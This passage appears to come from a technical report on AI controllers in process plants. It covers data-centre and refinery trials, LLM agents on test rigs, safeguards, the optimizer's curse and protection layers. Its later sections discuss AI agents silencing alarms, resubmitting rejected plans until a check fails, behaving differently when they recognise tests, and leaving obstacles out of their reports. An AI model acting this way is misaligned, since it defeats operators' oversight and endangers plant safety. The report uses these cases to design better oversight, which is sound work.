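The team dealt with this by changing one setting in the model, such as the number of chillers, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected. They decided whether to put a new version into service mainly by its combined score on these tests. To get networks that passed, they accepted a higher prediction error and threw out the old controller's records, which were about ten times as numerous as the AI's own. MPC engineers make the same check more easily by reading their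 model's coefficients.

The limits also caused trouble, because facility managers could tell when a situation was unacceptable but had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action, so the building went back to Trane's controller. Others ruled out moves that Trane's controller made routinely. The team left the number of running chillers to a fixed rule, because a chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

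The AI also adapted to a faulty thermometer. One chiller's outlet sensor read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor, so the AI set that chiller to 47 °F to reach its 45 °F target. This saved energy, but it also hid an instrument fault, as a constant bias update does. If a technician then recalibrated the sensor, the same setting would produce water 2 °F too warm until the networks learned the new relation. They retrained every day, but each day added only about 290 records.

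### A distillation column run by two valves

Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, ran its first long trial on a harder process. The trial used a column at a plant in Yokkaichi, then owned by JSR, that separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points and is heated partly by waste heat. Rain or snow can upset the column quickly. Staff had tried and failed to automate two of its valves with ordinary and advanced controls, so operators set them by hand.

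Yokogawa (2022) reports that the project took 18 months. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained a policy on it. They checked the policy against past records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live data. They also asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the operators typed the policy's valve settings into the control system before the engineers let the policy change the valves directly.

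The policy then ran the valves continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The plant's interlocks stayed in place, and staff had planned what to do if the AI failed. The column made only saleable product, and operators mostly watched. They were nervous at first because the policy moved the valves in ways they had not thought of, and several phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop it. Operators who feel they need to ask before overriding a controller may act too late.

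The plant adopted the policy in March 2023 after nearly a year of further service, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports a 40 per cent saving over manual control in the steam used to hold the liquid level. The company also reports that the same model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown, but its later article on the plant describes a new and more stable version that took over in April 2022. Both reports can be true if the old version still worked, but the new version would then have produced most of the year's record. That makes the record weaker evidence that a policy can keep working after changes to a plant without retraining.

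Staff describe the policy as 100 per cent reliable. A year without a problem is encouraging, but a policy that averaged three problems a year would still have none in about one year in 20. If the policy fails, an operator has to go back to setting two difficult valves by hand, with less practice every year. That is a weaker fallback than the PID loops behind most MPCs.

### Two units at the Kawasaki refinery

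The refiner ENEOS moved to continuous operation more gradually. With the AI company Preferred Networks, it first ran a butadiene unit at its Kawasaki refinery under AI control for two days, as Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) describes. AI has controlled the unit continuously since January 2023, according to a Preferred Networks announcement (2023).

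A crude distillation unit followed in January 2024. Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation of crude oil* (2024) reports that the system monitors 24 key variables and adjusts 13 valves at once. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* adds that the unit has as many as 930 sensors. ENEOS (2024) also reports stable control while the refinery switched crudes. This is a valuable test because the soft sensor at the Singapore refinery had the most trouble with changes of crude.

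ENEOS describes the results as better than manual operation. Refineries commonly use MPC on crude units, so a comparison with a well-maintained MPC would show more about what the learned system adds.

### Projects of 2025 and 2026

Three newer projects are at different stages. Yokogawa (2025) describes several cooperating policies at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Honeywell (2026) describes an AI control-room system at Borouge's petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. In November 2026, Evonik described COMPAS, a system that its Oxeno business uses in Germany and Belgium.

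| Project | What has run | Reported result | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco, Fadhili | Direct control of gas treatment | 10–15% less steam and amine, about 5% less power | Detailed evaluation unfinished in October 2025 |
| Borouge, Ruwais | Proof of concept in the live plant | Potential for higher efficiency and reliability | Further demonstration and wider use |
| Evonik Oxeno, Marl and Antwerp | Advice to operators | About 6% less steam per unit of product | Hoped-for savings of 9–18% |

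At Fadhili, the policies control a unit that uses an amine solution to remove acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa again trained them on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, with the plant's existing safety functions in place. The company reports far fewer manual interventions, but it has not published the length of the trial or what it compared the policies with. As with any count of overrides, a drop could mean that the policies controlled the unit better or that operators checked them less.

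Less information is available about Ruwais. Indian Chemical News (2026) reports Borouge's estimates of potential rather than measured gains: up to 20 per cent more efficiency, 20 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower operating costs. When Honeywell launched the product in June, it gave no duration, controlled variables or safeguards. It did report that in several pilots the system predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead. Judging by the times in the simulator experiments, that would often be long enough to take over from a failed controller but too short to resolve a malfunction. The value of the warning also depends on how many predicted alarms never occur, which Honeywell has not reported.

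Evonik's COMPAS system recommends, within seconds, efficient settings for separating 1-butene, and an operator decides whether to use them. Evonik's engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions with a physical model that they had checked against plant data, then trained fast AI models to reproduce the results. Training on simulations lets the system cover conditions in which the plant has rarely or never run. But the system also reproduces any error in the physical model, and training on more simulations from the same model would not correct it. Google's operators found this kind of advice too laborious to follow by hand, so if COMPAS's advice proves good, Evonik may face pressure to let the system apply the settings automatically.

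Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) reports that at an industry panel in June, even speakers from automation and software suppliers agreed that AI would not replace existing control systems. They considered the Middle East furthest along with AI, and North American companies more cautious because earlier digital projects had disappointed them.

### Language-model agents on test rigs and simulators

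Published tests of language-model agents have mostly used laboratory equipment and simulators. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had agents hold the average temperature of two small heaters at a target while a fan cooled one of them. One agent proposed the power for each heater. Others checked whether the proposal would move the temperature towards the target and whether the power was between 0 and 0.3 watts, and sent bad proposals back with an explanation. The researchers also repeated the test on a digital twin, a simulation of the same heaters. The average errors, in degrees, were:

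| Controller | Real heaters | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 1.29 |
| Llama models | – | 1.88 and 2.12 |

On the twin, where every controller faced the same conditions, the best model's error was about three times PID's, although the paper describes the agents' performance as similar to PID's. PID is also far cheaper and needs no network connection.

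Some of the mistakes were elementary. One model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and another ignored heat losses. One forecast was 3.3 degrees too high after only 30 seconds. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their mistakes are poor evidence of what current models would do.

The delay is a more general problem. On the real heaters, each decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds. The heaters kept warming or cooling in the meantime, so the readings no longer matched the model's predictions, which led to more rejected proposals. On the twin, the researchers paused the simulation while the model computed each decision, but a real plant can't be paused. A delay of half a minute hardly matters for an agent that changes a column's setpoint every hour, but it is too long for a fast pressure loop.

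In a second test, the models had to find a route from a fault to normal operation through a map of permitted steps, and a separate check rejected invalid routes. On the largest maps, GPT-4o's first route was valid 80 per cent of the time, and with up to five corrections it always found a valid one. A small Llama model improved only from 25 to 30 per cent, because it kept proposing routes that the check had already rejected. A check can stop a bad plan, but the plant still needs a fallback if the model doesn't find a good one. Vyas and Mercangöz's design includes one, either a cautious controller or a person, but in the heater test the system applied the best action available when its attempts ran out.

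Other work covers more of the range between a chat assistant and a controller. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) compares three language-model controllers on a physical greenhouse testbed: one with only a prompt, one that can query a database and one that can use predictions. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), a digital twin turns plant data into descriptions of events, and agents respond with commands to automation equipment. In *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026), Liang, Groll and Sin connected an agent to a commercial process simulator. The agent looked for improvements to a process and optimised it step by step, which is closer to an engineer's design work than to running a plant.

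*Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) tested smaller models on simulated heating of a single zone. It proposes testing on real hardware next, to see how the controller handles noisy sensors and imperfect actuators. The organisers of *LLMs and Agents for Process Industries*, an IFAC World Congress workshop in August 2026, called results in the field "intriguing but preliminary".

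### The safeguards

Most of the safeguards in the three best-documented trials are older than learned controllers:

| Safeguard | Google data centres | Two buildings | Yokkaichi column | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | Yes, within a narrowed range | 59 limits | Existing interlocks | MPC |
| Second check before execution | Local control system | Building control system | Operators, before direct control began | Partly MPC, whose setpoints the plant's controls can limit |
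| Uncertainty threshold | Yes | Spread of ten networks | Not reported | Soft sensors (T², Q and the reliance index) |
| Automatic return to old controller | Yes | Yes | Not reported, but staff had a plan for AI failures | MPC, through the watchdog timer |
| Operator override | Yes | Yes | Yes | PID and MPC |
| Untouched safety instrumented system | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | General plant safety practice |

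The uncertainty threshold has changed the most. A soft sensor's T² describes the plant's current condition, while the ten networks in the buildings evaluated each possible action in that condition. A learned controller needs a check on its actions because it can propose an unfamiliar one even when every reading is normal.

The six safeguards are not six independent layers of protection. In the buildings, the AI's networks and the monitor that checked whether the AI had broken a limit used the same sensors. If the main supply thermometer read too low, the AI could let the water get too warm while the monitor reported no violation. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, but it protects only against the dangers its designers listed, which would not include warm water in an office building.

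### What the trials have not tested

The published results come from plants that were already running. The Texas City accident happened during a start-up, when conditions were far from normal. Learning to balance two valves at a steady level does not require a policy to learn how to fill an empty column. Yokogawa's policy returned to service after a shutdown, but the companies do not report that it carried out the restart.

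A 35-day trial will probably miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once every two years on average has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in 35 days, and a 39 per cent chance of appearing in a year. A simulator can produce such faults on demand, but only the ones its builders thought of.

There is also little evidence on drift over several years. The Kawasaki and Yokkaichi systems have been in service long enough to provide it, but the companies have published summaries rather than yearly figures for errors, overrides and retraining. In the buildings, the networks changed every day, so the trial ended with a different controller from the one it began with. The savings grew over time, but Luo and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from learning, software fixes or cooler weather. The trial was also too short for them to switch off individual safeguards and corrections and see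 which ones mattered.

The safeguards have been only partly tested. Because the trials alternated the controllers, each building went through the handover about 90 times, and the automatic return to the old controller also worked when the AI broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Those events show that the return can work, but not how often it failed to act when it should have, because the log does not record missed violations. Finding out would take a trial like the one on the ANR engine, in which testers deliberately fed false signals to the controller. They would also have to falsify the readings that the safeguards use, cut the connection in the middle of a move, and check whether the plant still returned to its old controller.

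## Which practices carry over to more capable controllers

The plant trials borrowed most of their safeguards from soft sensors and MPC, and those safeguards depend on conditions that may not hold for a more capable controller. A refinery can check a soft sensor because an independent reference measurement arrives before an error has done much harm. Engineers can specify its operating envelope. If the estimate fails, the operator has time to switch to something simpler, such as a temperature loop. Its formula also gives the same estimate for the same readings whether or not anyone is checking, so a test shows how it will behave in service.

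Even soft sensors do not always meet these conditions. The Slovnaft depropanizer, for example, has only one laboratory result every four days. But each practice needs only some of the conditions. An override needs a fallback and enough time, but not a reference measurement if the operator notices the trouble some other way. An acceptance test needs a reference measurement and a model that behaves the same after the test, but it does not need a fallback.

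### Acting on an estimate selects for its errors

Suppose ten set points are equally good, and a model estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 units. For an operator who reads any one of these estimates, it will be right on average, but a controller that picks the set point with the highest estimate will pick the one with the largest upward error. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the model overestimates the chosen set point by about 0.77 units on average.

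Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*. In their simplest case, which the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are equally good, the error is one unit, and the best-looking option is overrated by 0.85 units.

The same thing happens when the model estimates how much room is left below a safety or quality limit. The controller then needs a wider margin the more candidates it compares. With an error of 0.5 units and equal true values, the figures are:

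| Candidates compared | Average overrating of the chosen one | Margin that keeps the risk of a breach at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.64 |

A margin of 0.82 that engineers validated on an advisory soft sensor would fail about 40 per cent of the time if a controller used the same model to choose among ten set points.

Real set points are not equally good, which helps. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to their original figures, and in the corrected figures too the overrating shrinks as the true values move apart. If the true values vary normally with standard deviation τ and the errors with standard deviation σ, the average overrating for ten candidates is

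1.54 σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With σ and τ both at 0.5, this gives 0.54 units. The chosen set point is also truly better than the average one by 0.54 units, so optimising still helps, but the actual gain is only half the forecast gain. Errors at neighbouring set points also tend to be similar, so the 100,000 combinations that the AI in the two buildings could compare give far fewer than 100,000 independent chances of error.

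A bias update adds the same correction to all ten forecasts. This can bring their average back to the right level, but it doesn't change their ranking, so the controller keeps choosing the same overrated set point. If engineers correct the forecast only at the set point the plant has tried, the controller moves to the next most overrated one. About half of the ten errors are positive, so if the true values are equal, the controller will try about five set points before it settles. If each correction takes several days of laboratory results, the plant will perform worse than forecast for weeks.

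Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what engineers would have expected beforehand, by an amount that depends on its uncertainty. With a prior mean of μ, an estimate x becomes

μ + (x − μ) τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Shrinking the estimated gains toward the prior mean lowers the forecast. This doesn't change the choice if all the estimates are equally uncertain, but it can if some are less certain than others. With a prior mean of 0 and τ = 1, a set point with an estimated gain of 3.0 and σ = 0.5 drops to 2.4, while one with an estimated gain of 3.5 and σ = 1.5 drops to 1.1, so the controller should take the first. The penalty for disagreement among the ten networks in the buildings had a similar effect. Both methods work only if the uncertainty estimates are accurate, and estimates based on disagreement will be too low when the networks share a mistake.

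A hidden reference measurement works without that assumption. The plant keeps some laboratory results, or a second analyser, out of the model's training and bias updates and out of the controller's choices. Otherwise the controller will also exploit the reference's faults. If a partly blocked sample line makes the product look purest at low flow, a controller that uses that analyser will tend towards low flow, and the analyser's readings will make that choice look good. A separate sample sent to the laboratory would reveal the error.

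With one laboratory sample a day, holding back every fourth gives four hidden results in 16 days. If the laboratory error is 0.5 units and each result follows a new choice among the ten set points, the gap between forecast and result will average 0.77 units, with a standard error of about 0.29. With four results, that gap is usually large enough to notice. Holding results back leaves a quarter fewer for bias updates. Engineers must also not keep retuning the controller until the hidden results look good, because those results then become part of the selection.

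Reinforcement learning has the same problem during training. An algorithm that learns Q by repeatedly taking the highest estimate carries its overestimates into later ones. Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) reduces this by using one estimate to choose the action and a second, trained on different samples, to estimate that action's value.

### The practices compared

| Practice | MPC | Reinforcement-learning policy | Language-model agent |
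|---|---|---|---|
| Reference checks | Hold, with some hidden samples | Change: compare results with the old controller's | Fail for most one-off plans |
| Envelope limits | Hold | Change: limit sequences of actions too | Hold for commands, fail for plans |
| Drift statistics | Hold | Change: keep a fixed version for comparison | Change: also test every new model version |
| Override | Holds | Holds if a simpler controller exists | Changes: needs a safe stopping point after each step |
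| Alarms | Hold | Hold | Change: keep them out of the agent's control |
| Incident records | Hold | Change: store every trained version | Change: replay each case many times |

An MPC predicts quantities that the plant later measures, so engineers can chart its prediction errors much as they chart a soft sensor's residuals. A policy outputs an action, and no laboratory can measure what the best action would have been. Engineers can measure only the results of the action taken, and they need something to compare those results with.

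The alternating days in the two buildings provided such a comparison, and a plant could continue it permanently on a smaller scale by running the old controller one day in fourteen. If daily energy use varies by 10 per cent after adjustment for weather and load, 26 such days a year would measure the policy's saving to within about four percentage points. The plant would give up about 7 per cent of the saving, but it would also keep the fallback in working order and give operators regular practice with it. This suits a cooling plant better than a column where every change of controller risks spoiling product.

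Engineers can check an agent's diagnosis against what a technician finds on opening the equipment. That may take weeks, or never happen if the symptom goes away after the agent's plan is carried out, and then nobody can tell whether the plan was right or the fault cleared by itself. Engineers can instead test the agent on faults whose cause they already know, from a simulator or stored data. But even if it diagnoses 60 such faults without a mistake, its true error rate could still be nearly 5 per cent, and the faults it meets in operation will differ from the test faults.

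Envelope limits carry over more easily because ordinary software can enforce them on any controller. It can block a valve opening above 40 per cent regardless of how the controller chose it. For a learned policy, limits on single actions are not enough. Two steam settings may each be safe, but switching between them every five minutes can fatigue the metal of a heat exchanger. A model predictive controller (MPC) normally penalises each move, which discourages this. A learned policy needs either a similar penalty in its reward or, more reliably, an external limit on how often it may reverse direction.

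An agent limited to 20 commands can still combine them into 3.2 million different five-step plans, and testing them all in a simulator at one minute each would take about six years. The list of commands is a very useful limit on what the agent can do, but engineers cannot claim to have validated the agent within that limit, as they can for a soft sensor. If the agent can also write code or reach other computers, the list no longer limits it. The agent's inputs are also harder to check. T² can flag an unusual temperature, but no equally well-understood statistic can flag a misleading sentence in a maintenance note.

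Checking each plan before execution helps, but an agent that keeps submitting bad plans can eventually get one through. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad plans. If its mistakes are independent, an agent that responds to each rejection with a different bad plan has a 23 per cent chance of getting one through in five attempts. The plant should therefore switch to its fallback after two or three rejections.

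The charts for detecting drift work on a policy's results as they do on a soft sensor's residuals, but daily retraining may hide a plant's decline because the policy adapts to it. Running a frozen copy of the policy alongside, without letting it act, shows how much the adaptation is hiding. An agent's supplier can also replace its model with a new version while the plant stays the same. The company running the plant needs the right to refuse or delay the new version until it has run its own test cases on it.

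When an operator switches off an MPC, the PID loops keep controlling the plant, but switching off an agent may leave a job half done. If the agent is moving the flow from one pump to another and the operator stops it after the first pump has shut down but before the second has come up to speed, the override interrupts the flow. The plant must therefore be able to wait safely after every command in a plan, and the check should reject any plan that doesn't allow this. An agent may be easier to override than a policy in another respect, because it might act once an hour rather than every few minutes, which gives operators more time to check. However, operators who have seen it give good advice for months may not use that time.

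The override and the alarms must also work without anything the agent can write to. If an agent can acknowledge or shelve alarms, it may clear the one that would have made an operator look. An agent's own message that it is in trouble is useful, but an alarm needs a source outside the agent, such as the thermometer or a timer that expires when a step takes too long. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists an OpenAI finding that supports this caution: the company's two newest models were more likely than an earlier one to leave known obstacles out of their reports on finished work.

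That finding also applies to incident investigations. The agent's written account of what it did is evidence, but investigators should rebuild the sequence from the control system's own log. An MPC makes exactly the same moves when its inputs are replayed, but an agent may not, so engineers have to replay the case repeatedly and report how often the mistake recurs. If the agent repeats the mistake in 3 of 20 replays, the true rate is probably between 3 and 38 per cent. That range is wide, but it still distinguishes a freak event from a recurring one. Engineers can't run these replays if the supplier has withdrawn the model, so the contract should keep old versions available for investigation.

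### Capable models under test

A language model could behave differently during a test, because the text it reads can reveal that it is being tested. For instance, a simulated plant may have no old maintenance notes and a serious fault in the first minute. Soft-sensor engineers never had to consider this problem, since a soft sensor responds only to its readings. The same is true of a frozen policy, although a simulator may never produce the noisy readings the policy will receive in the plant.

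OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's most capable public model, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already cautioned that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings. Similarly, the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes.

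In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, meaning a model that acts on aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

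This review was a lighter check than an emission test. EPA requires testers to measure the stack gas, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. That is more like reviewing a vendor's validation file, which can expose a weak argument but not a wrong measurement. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change.

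When a plant judges an agent to be low-risk, it should record why for each hazard, so that engineers know what to re-examine when the model changes. If the agent is safe because it cannot yet work out how to defeat a check, that judgement no longer holds once the supplier delivers a more capable version. A mechanical stop that keeps a valve from opening beyond 40 per cent will still work after the upgrade.

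Capable models also make simple mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

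An acceptance test that tries each case once would miss much of this. An agent that makes one decision an hour and is right 97 per cent of the time would make about five wrong decisions a week. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text, so a plant would do better to send an agent the numbers from its instruments than a picture of the operator's screen.

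These findings do not show how often a model would fail in a plant. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so models fail more often on this set than they would in ordinary work. They also used single questions without tools, whereas a plant agent works through many steps with software that can catch some errors and let others build up. Anthropic's report and METR's review concern catastrophic harm from very capable models, mostly in use inside an AI company. A policy that sets 12 variables in a cooling plant reads no instructions and has no broad knowledge that could help it recognise a test. No published plant or simulator trial reports an agent that behaved worse in service because it had recognised its tests, but the trials were not designed to find one.

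Engineers at a plant can check for such a difference by testing the agent on recorded data with the real equipment names, notes and timing, then comparing its decisions with those it makes in similar conditions in service. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing an unsafe-decision rate of 1 per cent in tests from 3 per cent in service, they would need about 760 decisions from each. An agent that decides once an hour makes that many in about a month, but somebody has to judge them all. Until that is done, passing a simulator test is weaker evidence for an agent than it would be for an MPC.

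### Whether protection layers are enough

Engineers can try to make safety independent of a controller that is hard to test. IEC 61511 and HSE both take this approach, and Vyas and Mercangöz apply it to the language-model agent in *OperAItor*. A safety trip with its own gauge and valve acts at the same pressure whether a broken control loop, a tired operator or a highly capable agent caused the rise, so the trip's designers do not have to understand the agent.

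Nancy Leveson, a system-safety researcher at MIT, argues that a system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe, because accidents also arise from interactions between parts that work as designed. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) gives the example of a computer that controlled a batch reactor. Its programmers had been told to make it leave all its controls unchanged and sound an alarm if a fault occurred. A gearbox signalled low oil just after the computer had added catalyst, as it was starting to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the flow low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents went into the atmosphere, although nothing had broken and the software had followed its specification.

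Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, recommending that hazards be identified for the whole system, including the people and organisations around it, and that constraints then be set to keep the system away from those hazards. Dobbe (2025) makes the same case in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, arguing against what Dobbe sees as a mainly technical view of safety in the International AI Safety Report. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also draws on Leveson's work for lessons from past disasters.

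In Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis, engineers examine each control action and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. For an agent that switches from one pump to another, they would ask what happens if the second pump starts late or an operator stops the agent halfway. They also ask what error in the controller's model of the plant could lead to such a mistake, and which missing or delayed signal could cause that error. At the reactor, asking when it is dangerous to hold the cooling water constant would have exposed the flaw before anyone wrote the program.

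A defender of protection layers can answer that the relief valve worked and kept the reactor from bursting. The plant lacked one more layer, a high-temperature trip that fully opened the cooling water. On this view, engineers need not foresee every interaction, because any that ends in an explosion must first push a pressure, temperature or level too far, and an independent sensor can detect that. This argument is strong for plants, where errors lead to disaster through a few physical quantities. System-theoretic analysis produces a list of dangerous situations but no failure rate, and nobody can be sure that the list is complete.

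System safety specialists reply that somebody has to decide which trips to install. At Texas City, reviewers had judged that overfilling was not a credible danger. When it happened, the relief valves opened as designed and sent liquid to a vent stack that could not handle it safely. Designers partly base such judgements on what they expect operators and controllers to do, so an agent that uses equipment in untried combinations may reach a state they had reasonably ruled out. People also have to keep the layers of protection working. The independent switch at Buncefield did not work because a contractor had misunderstood the purpose of its padlock. An agent that helps to plan maintenance can weaken a trip without sending it any commands if it postpones the trip's test to keep production up.

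How often accidents get past a protection layer also depends on the controller. A trip that fails once in 200 demands will allow about one accident every 200 years if it is needed once a year. If a controller runs the plant closer to its limits, so that the trip is needed ten times a year, the same trip will allow about one every 20 years. The usual SIL figures for functions that act on demand assume no more than about one demand a year. Engineers can count demands easily, and a rising count is a good reason to keep a learned controller further from the plant's limits before anything has failed.

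The defenders can accept most of this and still keep their main point. They can bar the agent from maintenance planning, count the demands on the trips, and review the list of trips whenever the controller gains a new command. But these are constraints on the whole system, of the kind Leveson and Dobbe ask for, and engineers would not discover the need for them by examining the trip alone. For an MPC, or a policy that adjusts a dozen settings within fixed limits, an ordinary hazard review and well-maintained trips probably cover most of the danger, because engineers can list what the controller can do. For an agent that can rearrange equipment, engineers have to do the wider analysis first to determine which trips the plant needs and what the agent must never be able to touch.

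Neither side has tested its position on a plant with a capable agent. A useful trial would have two teams prepare the same simulated plant, one with a conventional review and trips, and the other with those plus Leveson's method. A third group would then introduce awkward combinations of faults, agent decisions and maintenance errors, and count how many led to a dangerous state under each design. Besides explosions, the count should include spoiled product, excess emissions and worn equipment, which most trips are not designed to prevent.
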